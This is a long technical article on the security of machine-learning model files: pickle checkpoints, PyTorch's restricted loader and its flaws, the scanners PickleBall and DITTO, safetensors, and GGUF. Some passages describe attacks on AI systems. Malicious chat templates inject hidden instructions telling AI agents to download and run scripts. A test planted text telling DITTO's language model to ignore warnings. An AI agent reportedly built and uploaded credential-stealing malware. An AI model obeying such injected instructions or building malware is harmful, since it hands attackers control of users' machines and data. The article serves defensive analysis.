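For now the question is hypothetical, because standard Python doesn't use `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` even for scripts. In *Adding support for Linux IMA (Integrity Measurement Architecture)*, a thread on Python's discussion forum, a developer offered to add it. The reply was that it probably wasn't "on the table currently", partly because users would expect complete protection and the project lacks the staff to promise that. The developer had looked for progress in other interpreters and found only an open request for Perl.

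A separate, hardened version of Python exists as a proof of concept. Salaün (2025) described adapting interpreters as one of the next steps. `torch.load` doesn't make the request, and no other model loader is publicly known to make it.

### Python's own hooks

The forum reply recommended audit hooks, which have been part of Python since version 3.8. *PEP 578* (Dower, 2018), the proposal that introduced them, starts from the same problem: the kernel treats Python's files as ordinary data, so its controls on programs don't apply to them. The proposal added two mechanisms.

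Python uses the function `io.open_code` to open files that it will execute. Normally the function just opens the file, but an organisation can build a version of Python in which the function verifies a signature first. Dower (2019) thought that Python might one day connect the function to the kernel by default, using a forerunner of `AT_EXECVE_CHECK`.

Even that wouldn't have covered models, because the proposal deliberately excludes pickles from `io.open_code`. It excludes them because people generally consider code execution during pickle loading "malicious rather than intentional". That fairly describes what users expect, but it doesn't fit the format very well, since loading a harmless checkpoint may involve hundreds of calls.

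Pickle uses the other mechanism, audit events. Whenever the standard pickle machine looks up a callable, Python passes the names of the module and the callable to any hooks the organisation has installed. In the `OrderedDict` example, a hook receives `collections` and `OrderedDict`. It can record them, or raise an error that stops the loading before the call. It doesn't receive the call's arguments, so any check it makes must rely on the names alone. Dower expected organisations to use hooks mostly for logging, and the proposal says they are not a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what code can do.

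Hooks also work only if every part of Python that executes code triggers them. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-2297* describes a flaw in which Python imported an old kind of compiled file without opening it through `io.open_code`. A hook meant to check these files therefore received no event, and their code ran unchecked.

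## Restricted loaders and scanners

People who load pickle files from strangers can protect themselves with a restricted loader, which lets the pickle machine use only approved callables, or with a scanner, which reads the file beforehand and warns about suspicious callables. Both tools matter partly because many model makers still use pickle.

### How much pickle remains

Kellas and colleagues surveyed the file formats in Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of these 16,661 repositories contained a pickle file. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickle. Repositories with pickle files had about 2.1 billion downloads a month, but most of those downloads came from repositories that also offered the model in safetensors, a data-only format. The total therefore doesn't show how many people loaded the pickle version.

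The 929 repositories that Qin and colleagues found among 10,023 popular ones are only 9.3% of the total. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that pickle use fell by four fifths in little more than a year.

Kellas and colleagues included every repository that was popular in March 2025, however old, while Qin and colleagues included only those created between July 2025 and June 2026. A model from 2021 that people still download therefore counts in the earlier survey but not the later one. Many older repositories also keep a pickle copy after the owner converts the model to safetensors. Because the surveys cover different repositories, both percentages could be correct at the same time.

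The surveys also identified pickle files differently. Kellas and colleagues used the file's extension, such as `.bin` or `.pt`, which they acknowledge is only a rough guide. Qin and colleagues started from a longer list of extensions and then checked the files. They accepted 8,859 files for which Hugging Face had a valid pickle scan and tested another 1,266 themselves. Of the files they tested, 685 used pickle, 580 didn't, and one was inaccessible.

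The later survey suggests that most makers of new, popular models choose other formats. Measuring a decline would require applying the same method to repositories created in different years.

Pickle files also appear in adapted versions of models that were first released without them. Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all released as safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found adapted versions whose publishers had added a pickle file containing the training settings.

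### PyTorch's approved list

PyTorch added its restricted loader, enabled by the `weights_only` setting, in version 1.13 in 2022. Two years later, *BC-Breaking Change*, an announcement by the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki, said that the restricted loader would become the default. It also mentioned an attack on a large training cluster at ByteDance, in which an intern had reportedly put hostile code into model checkpoints.

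The ordinary pickle machine imports whatever module a file names. Instead of importing anything, the restricted loader looks the name up in a list of callables that PyTorch has already loaded, and stops with an error if the name isn't there. In the 64-byte `OrderedDict` pickle, the name is at position 2 and the call is at position 30. The restricted loader finds `collections.OrderedDict` on its list and continues. If the file named a function that deletes files, loading would stop at position 2, before any call.

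Qin and colleagues reproduce the list from PyTorch 2.13.0. It has well over a hundred entries, but they are nearly all variations on a few kinds:

| Kind | Examples | Use in a checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Python containers and numbers | `OrderedDict`, `Counter`, `set`, `complex` | Hold tensors under their names, and other simple values |
| Descriptions | `float32`, `Size`, `device` | Give a tensor's number type, shape and hardware |
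| Tensors and storages | `Tensor`, `Parameter`, `FloatStorage` | Hold the numbers |
| Rebuilding functions | `_rebuild_tensor_v2`, `_rebuild_parameter` | Turn a storage into a tensor |
| A text function | `encode` | Turns text into bytes, which PyTorch's default protocol has no opcode for |

The loader also limits `BUILD`, the opcode that gives an object its saved data. According to PyTorch's documentation, `BUILD` works only on tensors, parameters, `OrderedDict` and types that the user has approved.

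This is enough for a checkpoint that contains only named tensors, but many contain more. Kellas and colleagues tried to list the callables in each file of the 1,500 most popular repositories that offered only pickle files, without running the files. They succeeded for 1,426. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model used a callable that isn't on PyTorch's default list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month.

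The 219 repositories contained only 36 different unlisted callables. The most common came from NumPy, Python's main library for numerical arrays, and from Hugging Face's Transformers library. Others came from smaller libraries for text or images. A file may refer to such callables because the model's maker saved the training settings along with the weights, or saved the whole model object instead of its tensors. In a typical case, from the PyTorch forum thread *UnpicklingError when loading a trained model*, the loader rejected a user's file because the file referred to the function NumPy uses to rebuild an array.

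### When a harmless model doesn't load

The error message in that thread lists two ways to continue, both recommended only for a trusted file. The user can add the rejected callable to the approved list, or turn `weights_only` off, which "can result in arbitrary code execution".

Adding a callable takes more judgement than the message suggests. Once a class is on the list, a checkpoint can create instances of it and set their data, so the user needs to know what the class does with untrusted data. PyTorch has a function that lists a checkpoint's unapproved callables without running the file, but it can miss types that are created only during loading. With some NumPy arrays, a user can approve everything the function lists and still get another error about a type it missed.

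Library developers can register classes with PyTorch so that their users don't have to. Megatron Core, NVIDIA's library for training large models, does this for its own classes, according to NVIDIA's *core.safe_globals*. It also has a separate restricted loader for one kind of extra data in its checkpoints, which accepts only plain containers, numbers, and PyTorch's tensors and storages.

Other libraries turn the restriction off. Kellas and colleagues describe a model with over a million downloads that finds names in English text. Users load it through the flair library. The model's files use callables that PyTorch doesn't approve, so flair's loading function sets `weights_only` to false. Someone who follows the model's instructions never sees the error and may not know that the protection is gone. The environment variable `TORCH_FORCE_WEIGHTS_ONLY_LOAD` overrides such choices, but then the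 flair model doesn't load.

PyTorch's documentation recommends turning the restriction off for old checkpoints that contain a whole model object. That is reasonable for one's own files, but with a stranger's checkpoint it removes the protection when it would be most useful.

### Two holes in the restricted loader

In April 2025 the vulnerability database OSV published a report on CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a malicious model run commands even with `weights_only` on. *PyTorch* (2025) credits Ji'an Zhou with discovering the flaw, which has a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

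The cause was an old checkpoint format based on tar archives, as Alexander Lent explains in Red Hat's *CVE-2025-32434 python-torch* (2025). PyTorch could load these files only with the ordinary pickle machine, and `torch.load` used it even when the program had selected the restricted one. PyTorch 2.6.0 added a check that prevents this.

The flaw also affected vLLM, a program for running language models. Its developers had fixed a vulnerability by turning `weights_only` on, but according to Corgea's *CVE-2025-24357*, that fix didn't solve the problem for anyone using an older PyTorch.

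A programmer who had to stay on PyTorch 2.1.2 tried to add ten later changes to it and got a series of errors. The answer in *Fix to make torch.load safer in Pytorch v2.1.2*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, was that the flaw matters only to people who load untrusted models, "which you shouldn't do in general!!" This agrees with Python's own warning about pickle, but people who load only trusted files have little need for a restricted loader.

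The other flaw, CVE-2026-24747, became public in January 2026. Here the restricted pickle machine was running as intended, but it didn't check its input carefully enough. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) gives two causes: the loader applied some opcodes to objects of the wrong type, and it didn't confirm that a storage's declared size matched the data in the archive. Either mistake could corrupt the program's memory, which may let an attacker run code. OSV again credits Zhou and rates the flaw's severity 8.8. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) lists all versions before 2.10.0 as affected and 2.10.0 as the fix.

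| | CVE-2025-32434 | CVE-2026-24747 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Files in an old format went to the unrestricted pickle machine | Missing checks on opcodes and storage sizes |
| Affected versions | 2.5.1 and earlier | All before 2.10.0 |
| Fixed in | 2.6.0 | 2.10.0 |

PyTorch's developers could have reviewed every function on the approved list and still missed both flaws, because neither came from a dangerous function on it. A restricted loader has to recognise the file's format, open the archive, follow the opcodes and work out how much memory to use, all using values that a hostile author can choose. The list limits which functions the file can call, but much of PyTorch is written in C++, where a wrong size can make a program read or write memory that belongs to something else.

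PyTorch's documentation now acknowledges this. It describes `weights_only` as narrowing the opportunities for attack, and warns that memory corruption "might still be possible". A file can also cause problems after it is loaded, for example if a program uses one of its tensors as indices and some are out of range. The restriction doesn't guard against denial of service either, such as a file that crashes the program or exhausts its memory.

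A restricted loader is still much safer than the ordinary pickle machine, which an attacker can exploit without a bug. An attacker has to find a new bug to get past an up-to-date restricted loader.

### PickleBall: a list for each library

PyTorch uses one default list of allowed functions for all libraries, which is why it rejects flair's models. A list long enough for every library would let each file call functions that only other libraries need. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, which makes a separate list for each kind of model by analysing the source code of the library that loads it.

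The program that trained a model is rarely public, but the library usually is, and its class definitions show most of what a saved model can contain. In the paper's example library, a `Model` has an attribute named `weights`, which is a `Tensor`, and loading a `Tensor` calls `read_weights_to_tensor` with a file name. PickleBall builds its policy as follows:

1. It starts with `Model`, which has no `__reduce__` method, so it allows files to import `Model`. It then adds the types of the class's attributes, in this case `Tensor`, to a queue.
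2. It takes `Tensor` from the queue and finds the `__reduce__` method. It allows files to import and call `read_weights_to_tensor`.
3. It looks at the function's argument. This is text, which needs no callable, so the queue is empty and the analysis stops.

PickleBall also queues a class's subclasses, because a saved model may contain any of them. The finished policy has one list of callables that a file may import and a shorter list of those it may call as functions. In the example, a file can create an empty `Model` and fill in its data, but the only function it can call is `read_weights_to_tensor`.

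A modified version of Python's pickle machine then enforces the policy. Because Python lets programs add attributes of any type to an object at any time, the analysis sometimes misses a callable that a harmless model needs. PickleBall therefore puts a placeholder on the stack for each unapproved import and raises an error only if something tries to use the placeholder. In 12 flair models, the missing callables belonged to training records that aren't used for predictions, so the models still worked.

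### How well PickleBall works

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models from 16 libraries. For each library, they wrote a program that loaded a model and made one prediction, and counted a success only if the result was the same as with ordinary pickle. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless models, and PyTorch's restricted loader, with its default list, loaded 157. Both stopped all 84 malicious ones.

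| Library | Harmless models | Loaded by `weights_only` | Loaded by PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair (text) | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (images) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| YOLOv11 (images) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Eleven others | 149 | 149 | 149 |
| Total | 252 | 157 | 201 |

PickleBall's benefit varied widely between libraries, which the totals don't show. For eleven of the libraries it made no difference, because PyTorch's list was already enough. It enabled nearly all the flair models to load, but fewer than a third of those for YOLOv11, a popular system for recognising objects in images. It also failed on two speech models that PyTorch's loader accepted, because their library loads a second pickle file while making a prediction, and that file calls something the policy doesn't allow.

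The two research groups explain the YOLO failures differently. Kellas and colleagues found that the files refer to the same class by different names, so a name in the file doesn't match the one in the policy. Qin and colleagues point to the files' use of potentially dangerous functions such as `getattr`, which fetches an attribute of an object by name. Keeping better track of the names might fix the first problem, but it is harder to approve a function that attackers also find useful.

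The perfect score on malicious files also needs careful interpretation, because all of these files called functions that have no place in a model, such as ones that run system commands, and any sensible list would have stopped them. PickleBall's policies allow much more than the models use. The YOLOv11 models imported 63 different callables and called 11 of them as functions, while the policy allowed 1,816 to be imported and 61 to be called.

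An attacker could try to do harm using only approved callables. PickleBall checks which functions a pickle file calls but not their arguments, so in the paper's example an attacker could still choose which file `read_weights_to_tensor` opens. Kellas and colleagues knew of no real attack of this kind on PickleBall or PyTorch's restricted loader, and they left open whether one is possible.

PickleBall is fast enough to be practical. It took a median of 14 seconds, and at most 30, to analyse a library, and it needs to repeat the analysis only when the library changes. Enforcing the policy added 0.42 milliseconds, or 1.75%, to the median loading time (the average increase was 2.62%). But the comparison was with the pickle machine written in Python. Python normally uses a faster one written in C, so a user who switched to PickleBall would probably notice a larger slowdown.

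Setting it up takes more effort than those times suggest, because the researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before the analysis would work, changing about 10 to 100 lines in each. They would like library developers to generate a policy with each release so that users don't have to.

### What scanners look for

A scanner leaves the loading to other software. It lists the callables in a file, compares them with its rules and reports the result. The user then decides what to do. For the `OrderedDict` pickle, it would find one name, `collections.OrderedDict`, and report no problem if its rules allow it.

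The three scanners in common use differ mainly in their rules. ModelScan warns about callables on a list of dangerous ones, while Fickling warns about any callable that isn't on a list of safe ones. PickleScan, which Hugging Face runs on the models it hosts, uses both approaches.

A list of dangerous callables is never complete. When Kellas and colleagues ran ModelScan on their 84 malicious files, it missed nine, and five of those used functions that weren't on its list. A list of safe callables produces false alarms instead. Fickling's default list covers only a few basic Python types, so it warns about almost every real model.

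Hugging Face's scanner warnings are hard to use. Of the 8,859 scanned files in the survey by Qin and colleagues, Hugging Face labelled 5,840 "safe", 2,998 "caution" and 21 "unsafe". The researchers inspected all 21 "unsafe" files by hand and found nothing malicious. Most were adapted YOLO models that use `getattr` to fetch part of the model's own object detector. An attacker could use the same function to fetch something dangerous, and a scanner that checks only names can't distinguish the two uses.

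A careful user can investigate a warning, as Kellas and colleagues did for the flair model, which Hugging Face's scanner had also marked as suspicious. They went through the file's operations and read flair's source code to confirm that each was normal, which few people who want to find names in a text will do.

### DITTO: judging how a function is used

Qin and colleagues' scanner, DITTO, tries to automate this kind of review. It has the real framework, such as PyTorch, open the model file, but intercepts the pickle instructions before the pickle machine can run them. An imitation of the pickle machine then steps through them. When it reaches an import, call or alteration that might be dangerous, it creates a symbol for the result instead of carrying out the operation, and records where that symbol goes next.

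The full record can be very long, so DITTO keeps only the suspicious steps and the ones they depend on. This reduces the average record from 2,995 steps to 404. In one malicious model, it reduced 258 steps to two: an import of Python's `eval` function, which runs text as code, and a call to it. DITTO then gives the remaining steps to a large language model, which classifies them as normal loading or an attack and writes a short explanation.

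The researchers compared DITTO with the three older scanners on PickleBench, their collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. Most of the malicious files come from the PickleBall study. The researchers found that one of the 84 in that study was harmless after inspecting it and running it in a sandbox.

| Scanner | Files scanned (of 1,051) | False alarms | Misses | Seconds per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
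| ModelScan | 833 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 |
| PickleScan | 1,033 | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 |
| Fickling | 1,039 | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 |
| DITTO | 1,051 | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 |

The false-alarm rate is a percentage of the harmless files that each scanner could scan, and the miss rate is a percentage of the malicious files it could scan, so a malicious file that a scanner couldn't read doesn't count as a miss. Seven of the malicious files were unreadable to all three older scanners, so PickleScan's 0% miss rate doesn't mean that it caught all 92. To be protected from every one of them, a user would have to treat "could not scan" as a warning.

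Even a low rate of false alarms matters when attacks are rare. If one file in 1,000 is malicious, then at the rates in the table PickleScan would raise about 287 false alarms for each malicious file, ModelScan about 49 and DITTO about seven. People soon stop reading alarms when hundreds are false for each real one, but seven is few enough to check.

DITTO may do somewhat worse outside the benchmark, because the same researchers built the scanner and the collection, and nine of the 92 malicious files use techniques that they already knew caused trouble for other scanners. DITTO's verdicts also depend heavily on the language model it uses. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the default, it caught every malicious file and raised an average of seven false alarms. With GPT-4.1-nano, it raised three false alarms but missed 24 malicious files, mostly demonstrations that ran a harmless command. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite,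 it made no mistakes.

The language model's verdict can also contradict its explanation. The researchers examined 20 false alarms from three runs. In seven of them, the explanation described normal loading but the verdict was "likely malicious". In the other 13, the record didn't contain enough information to show that the file was harmless.

An attacker may also include text in the file that tells the language model to ignore the warnings. The researchers tried this by hiding an attack among more than 800 ordinary steps, and DITTO still recognised it. The test was preliminary, and they accept that a more skilful attempt might work. By default, DITTO also sends its record to an outside company's server, which could be a problem for a confidential model.

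### When the scanner and the loader disagree

A scanner is useful only if it reads a file the same way as the software that will load it. Otherwise, it reports on instructions other than the ones that will run. For this reason, DITTO has the framework open the file, although it still relies on the user to choose the right loading function.

Scanners and loaders can also interpret the instructions themselves differently, because pickle has no official specification. Python includes three programs that read pickle files: the pickle machine written in Python, a faster one written in C, and the disassembler in `pickletools`. PickleScan and ModelScan use the disassembler, while other programs normally load files with the C version.

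Applegate and Kellas (2026), in *PICKLEFUZZER*, looked for cases where the three programs differ. Their tool generates random but valid pickles, by default with up to 20 opcodes before the final `STOP`, and gives each one to all three. It compares whether they report an error and what they have in storage at the end. Any difference counts as a finding, since there is no specification that defines the correct behavior.

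The tool found 14 differences. Applegate and Kellas judged that four of them could let a malicious file past a scanner. They reported all 14 to the Python Software Foundation, which maintains Python and had released six fixes by the time they wrote the paper. Random testing can't show that no differences remain, and the tool wasn't designed to find those involving malformed files.

This also affects people who inspect files by hand with the disassembler. Disassembling a file is still far safer than loading it, but the output is reliable only to the extent that the disassembler interprets the file as the pickle machine does.

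### What each defense gains and breaks

Kellas and colleagues tested two restricted loaders and two scanners on the same files, so the results are directly comparable. Unlike the other tools, the scanner ModelTracer checks a file by loading it and watching for suspicious requests to the operating system, such as starting a program or opening a network connection.

| Defense | Malicious files missed (of 84) | Harmless files rejected or flagged (of 252) | What the user gets |
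|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch's `weights_only` | 0 | 95 | A model or an error |
| PickleBall | 0 | 51 | A model or an error, sometimes only when using the model |
| ModelScan | 9 | 16 | A report before loading |
| ModelTracer | 40 | 0 | A report after the file's code has run |

ModelTracer may suit users whose main concern is false alarms, but it ignored files that only read or wrote data on disk, and it is safe to use only on an isolated machine.

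Mistakes by restricted loaders and scanners have different consequences. When a restricted loader rejects a harmless model, the user can't load it. The quickest remedy is to turn the restriction off, but a user who does that has no protection left. When a scanner wrongly flags a harmless model, the user can ignore the warning and load it anyway, but if the scanner misses a malicious model, the malicious code runs when the user loads the file.

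With `weights_only` on, a current version of PyTorch loads a checkpoint of plain tensors as usual. Models from libraries such as flair and YOLO are harder to load. PickleBall can load some of these safely if somebody prepares a policy. For the rest, the user can review the unapproved callables one by one, perhaps with a report like DITTO's as evidence, and allow only those that the model needs. This takes longer than turning the restriction off, but the loader will still stop a file that calls anything else.

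A restricted loader also avoids the problem of disagreement, because the same program applies the rules and carries out the opcodes. A scanner's report applies only to the file it read, and the publisher may later upload a different one. But a restricted loader protects only the programs that use it, while a model hub can scan a file once for everyone who downloads it, including people using PyTorch versions before 2.6.

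## Formats that hold only data, and code that arrives beside them

Restricted loaders and scanners both have to handle the calls in a pickle file. A data-only format contains no such calls, because its specification has no instruction for calling code. The best-known one is safetensors, which Hugging Face released in 2022. According to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions*, it can hold numeric information such as weights but not the model's architecture. The missing parts have to come from elsewhere, often from other files in the same repository.

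### A safetensors file, byte by byte

A safetensors file starts with eight bytes that give the length of the header. The header comes next, as JSON text, and lists each tensor's name, number type, and shape, and the positions where its data starts and ends. The model's numbers fill the rest of the file.

An example in Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* saves two small tensors of zeros: `embedding`, with 2 rows and 2 columns, and `attention`, with 2 rows and 3 columns. Each number takes up 4 bytes, so the tensors need 16 and 24 bytes. The library's source code, docs.rs' *safetensors/tensor.rs*, sorts tensors by number type and then by name, so `attention` comes first. The header is one line of text:

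```json
{"attention":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,3],"data_offsets":[0,24]},"embedding":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[24,40]}}
```

`F32` stands for 32-bit floating-point numbers. The text is 130 bytes long, and the library adds six spaces to make the length a multiple of 8. The whole file takes up 184 bytes:

| Bytes | Contents |
|---|---|
| 0 to 7 | The number 136, the length of the header |
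| 8 to 137 | The JSON text |
| 138 to 143 | Six spaces |
| 144 to 167 | The six numbers of `attention` |
| 168 to 183 | The four numbers of `embedding` |

The offsets in the header are relative to the start of the data, which is byte 144. To load `embedding`, the library adds 24 to 144 and reads 16 bytes starting at byte 168. It doesn't import or call anything named in the file.

A user can also inspect a model without downloading its numbers. Hugging Face gives a short program that requests the first eight bytes of the language model GPT-2 from the hub, and then only the header. One entry in the header describes 768 numbers between offsets 223,154,176 and 223,157,248, a span of 3,072 bytes, or 4 bytes per number. PyTorch's mode for examining a checkpoint gives similar information but has to run the pickle machine.

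### Compared with ELF

A safetensors header gives the loader the location of each piece of the file, like the program headers in `greet`. A program can also map the file into memory, much as the kernel maps `greet`, but the mapping needs only read permission.

The safetensors format has no equivalent of the ELF fields that lead to running code: no entry point, dynamic linker path, list of libraries, relocation entries, initialization functions, or execute permission flag. If someone stored the machine code of `greet` in a tensor, the loader would return it as numbers.

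In a safetensors file, each tensor's data must start where the previous tensor's data ends, so two tensors can't overlap. This means the file can't record that PyTorch's array of even numbers is a view of the array from 1 to 9. The program has to save the even numbers as a separate copy, so doubling them after loading no longer changes the original array.

### No gaps, and nothing after the last tensor

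The library runs these checks before it returns any tensor:

1. The header is at most 100,000,000 bytes long and fits in the file.
2. It is valid JSON and has the expected fields.
3. The first tensor starts at offset 0, and each later one starts where the one before it ends.
4. Each tensor's shape and number type give the same size as its offsets. For `attention`, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24.
5. The last tensor ends exactly where the file ends.

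Changing the offsets of `embedding` to 32 and 48 would leave an eight-byte gap after `attention`, and the library would report an invalid offset. Adding a byte to the end of the file would make the fifth check fail. The kernel and the pickle machine both ignore such extra bytes.

docs.rs' *Crate safetensors* gives the reason for the rule, which is to prevent polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. A ZIP file's index is at the end, for example, so someone could append an archive to a model, and two programs would then read the same file as different things. The rule ensures that every byte of data belongs to a tensor listed in the header, but it doesn't restrict what those bytes are.

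The limit on the header has another purpose. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes it as protection against malformed files that use up a computer's memory.

The library doesn't check the weight values, and the format has no checksum, so a damaged weight can go unnoticed, as it can in a PyTorch checkpoint.

### What the security audit examined

In March 2023, two consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week reviewing the safetensors library for EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models. They read the code, ran automated analysis tools and wrote tests that saved and reloaded tensors. They wanted to know whether an attacker could run code or crash a program through the library, and whether the format's description was clear enough for different programs to read a file the same way. Their report, *EleutherAI, Hugging Face Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren,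 Hussain and colleagues, 2023), lists ten findings, none of high severity.

At the time, the library accepted extra data after the last tensor. The consultants demonstrated the problem with the report itself, which is both a PDF and a ZIP archive containing four safetensors files that are also valid in other formats. The library's developers then added the check on the end of the file.

The library also multiplied a tensor's dimensions without checking that the result fitted in the integer that stored it. In an 8-bit integer, 16 × 16 gives 0 instead of 256, and 64-bit integers wrap around in the same way at much larger sizes. A file could therefore declare an enormous tensor and still pass the size check. When a program used the tensor, the library would try to read past the end of the data and stop with an error, because Rust, the language it is written in, checks such accesses. Current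 versions reject the file when the multiplication overflows.

Another finding was that JSON parsers handle duplicate names differently. If a header lists the same tensor name twice, the reference library rejects it, Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the last entry, and a popular Go parser keeps the first. Two programs could therefore load different weights from one file, much as a scanner and a loader can interpret the same pickle differently. The format's description now forbids duplicate names, but according to docs.rs, some parsers may not enforce this. The header must also begin with an opening brace, according to docs.rs, but the reference library doesn't check this because its developers have commented out the line that would.

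Dahlgren and colleagues recommended replacing JSON with a binary header and adding magic and version numbers. The format still has none of these.

They also examined a script that converts PyTorch checkpoints to safetensors. It loaded each checkpoint with the unrestricted pickle loader, so converting a malicious one would run its code, even though the new file would contain only numbers. Anyone who converts a pickle file to safetensors either takes that risk or uses a restricted loader.

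In EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*, the sponsors reported that the consultants had found no critical flaw leading to code execution. The evidence is weaker than the title suggests, partly because the review took only two person-weeks. Dahlgren and colleagues also warned that their list of findings might be incomplete, and they rated the library's arithmetic and input handling as weak. The design of safetensors is a better reason to trust it, because the loader has very little to do.

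### GGUF and its metadata

People who run language models on their own computers often use GGUF, the file format used by llama.cpp and programs such as Ollama and LM Studio. According to *GGUF Format*, a guide to testing the software that reads these files, each file begins with a 24-byte header containing the letters `GGUF`, a version number (currently 3), the number of tensors and the number of metadata entries. The metadata comes next, a series of named values such as numbers, text and lists. Then an entry for each tensor gives its name, dimensions, number type and offset. The tensors' data comes last.

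By default, GGUF aligns tensor data to multiples of 32 bytes, according to Mintlify's documentation. In a GGUF version of the two-tensor example, `attention` would occupy bytes 0 to 23 of the data and `embedding` would start at byte 32. Eight bytes of padding would separate them, and a safetensors loader would reject a file with that gap.

The metadata makes a GGUF file self-contained. According to Mintlify, one goal of the format is for a single file to include everything needed to load the model, whereas a safetensors model normally needs several files.

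A loader for either format has to rely on numbers that the file's author chose until it has checked them. If a loader written in C reserves memory for the ten tensors declared in a header but copies in data for twelve, it can corrupt the program's memory. The unchecked storage sizes behind CVE-2026-24747 could do the same in PyTorch. *GGUF Format* therefore describes every field as "a potential attack surface". The claim on PyTorch's safetensors page that loading such a file "cannot run arbitrary code" is true only if the loader has no serious bug.

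### Is a chat template data?

A language model processes one continuous text, so chat software has to combine the messages of a conversation into one, with markers that show where each participant's turn begins and ends. Different models expect different markers. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* explains that a chat template handles this formatting. The template is a small program in the Jinja2 language, which a GGUF file stores in its metadata as `tokenizer.chat_template`. It can loop through the messages and conditionally add other text, such as descriptions of tools that the model may use.

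The GGUF loader reads the template as text without running it, so GGUF is a data-only format as far as loading is concerned. But the template is a program, and the software runs it later, before every reply. Switching to safetensors doesn't remove this program, because safetensors models have the same kind of template in a separate file.

How much harm a template can do depends on the program that runs it. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, explains that C++ programs use a restricted version of Jinja2 that doesn't run in Python, so the known tricks for reaching the operating system don't work there. A template can still change the model's input, for example by adding an instruction to the conversation that never appears in the chat window.

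### Five malicious models

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face for the security project Malspark. The scan found five malicious GGUF models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. The title of the post calls these downloads victims, but Hugging Face's figure doesn't measure how many people downloaded the models, and downloading one doesn't run anything.

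Two of the models came from a campaign that Düzgün calls Mir2k. After the last tensor, each file contained a Windows program for controlling a computer remotely. The entries in a GGUF file show where the last tensor ends, and loaders ignore whatever comes after it, so the models loaded and answered normally. On the day of the scan, the publisher changed both chat templates to include an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would extract the hidden program from the file and start it if the user ran the command.

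In this attack, the loader ignores the hidden program's bytes, the template only adds text, and the model only writes an answer. The program runs only if the user copies the command and runs it, whereas a malicious pickle can run its code when the file is loaded.

A second campaign, timdedid, tried to run code without the user's help. When a message contained a certain phrase, the template added a false instruction to download and run a script. The instruction was aimed at AI agents that can run commands on the user's computer and might obey without asking.

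A safetensors loader would have rejected the appended program, but it can't reject one hidden in the weights. *EvilModel* (2021), an earlier study that Düzgün mentions, hid malware in the least significant bits of a model's numbers. Loading such a model doesn't execute those bits.

Five models in 3.27 million repositories is about one in 650,000. That figure covers only malicious GGUF files still online that day, not malicious pickles or Python scripts, so it can't be used to estimate how many models on the hub are dangerous.

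### Python files in the repository

A Hugging Face repository usually contains `config.json`, which specifies what kind of model the weights belong to. If the Transformers library already includes the code for that kind of model, it needs none from the publisher. For a new design, the publisher can add Python files to the repository and point to them from `config.json`. Transformers is meant to run these files only if the user changes the option `trust_remote_code` from its default of false to true.

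If a user turns the option on, the publisher's code runs before the library reads any weights, so it runs whether the weights are in safetensors, in pickle or missing.

Somebody tried all of this in November 2026. The security company JFrog discovered the attempt, and ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises its findings. On 24 November, a new account published a supposed version of Meta's Llama model that contained code for stealing passwords and keys. JFrog is highly confident that ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, built and uploaded it, but hasn't identified the person who directed the agent. The repository had three ways to run hostile code:

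| Where the code was | What would run it | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| Python files | Transformers with `trust_remote_code` on | Leaving the option off |
| Two pickle files | The ordinary pickle machine | The default restriction in PyTorch 2.6 and later |
| The chat template | A server that runs templates in ordinary Jinja2 | The sandbox in Transformers |

Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that made it and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face showed no warning. It disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

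### When the option was off and the code ran anyway

`trust_remote_code` protects users only if the library checks it on every route a publisher's code can take. In 2026, researchers published several flaws in two Hugging Face libraries that failed to do this properly. One was Diffusers, the company's library for models that generate images.

| Flaw | Library | What went wrong | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
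| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | A configuration field could make the library fetch and run code without the check | 5.3.0 |
| CVE-2026-44513 | Diffusers | The check was in the download step, which some loads skipped | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-44827 | Diffusers | The check overlooked a file that the loader would run | 0.38.0 |
| CVE-2026-45804 | Diffusers | The files could change after the check | 0.38.0 |
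| CVE-2026-80047 | Transformers | The library saved a Python file to disk before asking for consent | No fix by 1 September 2026 |

The first flaw involved compute kernels, which are fast calculation routines unrelated to the Linux kernel. An optional package lets Transformers download them from the hub. An attacker could write a `config.json` that named their repository as the source, and Transformers would run the code from it. Pluto Security, which found the flaw, estimated that people downloaded the vulnerable versions 232 million times in six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026).

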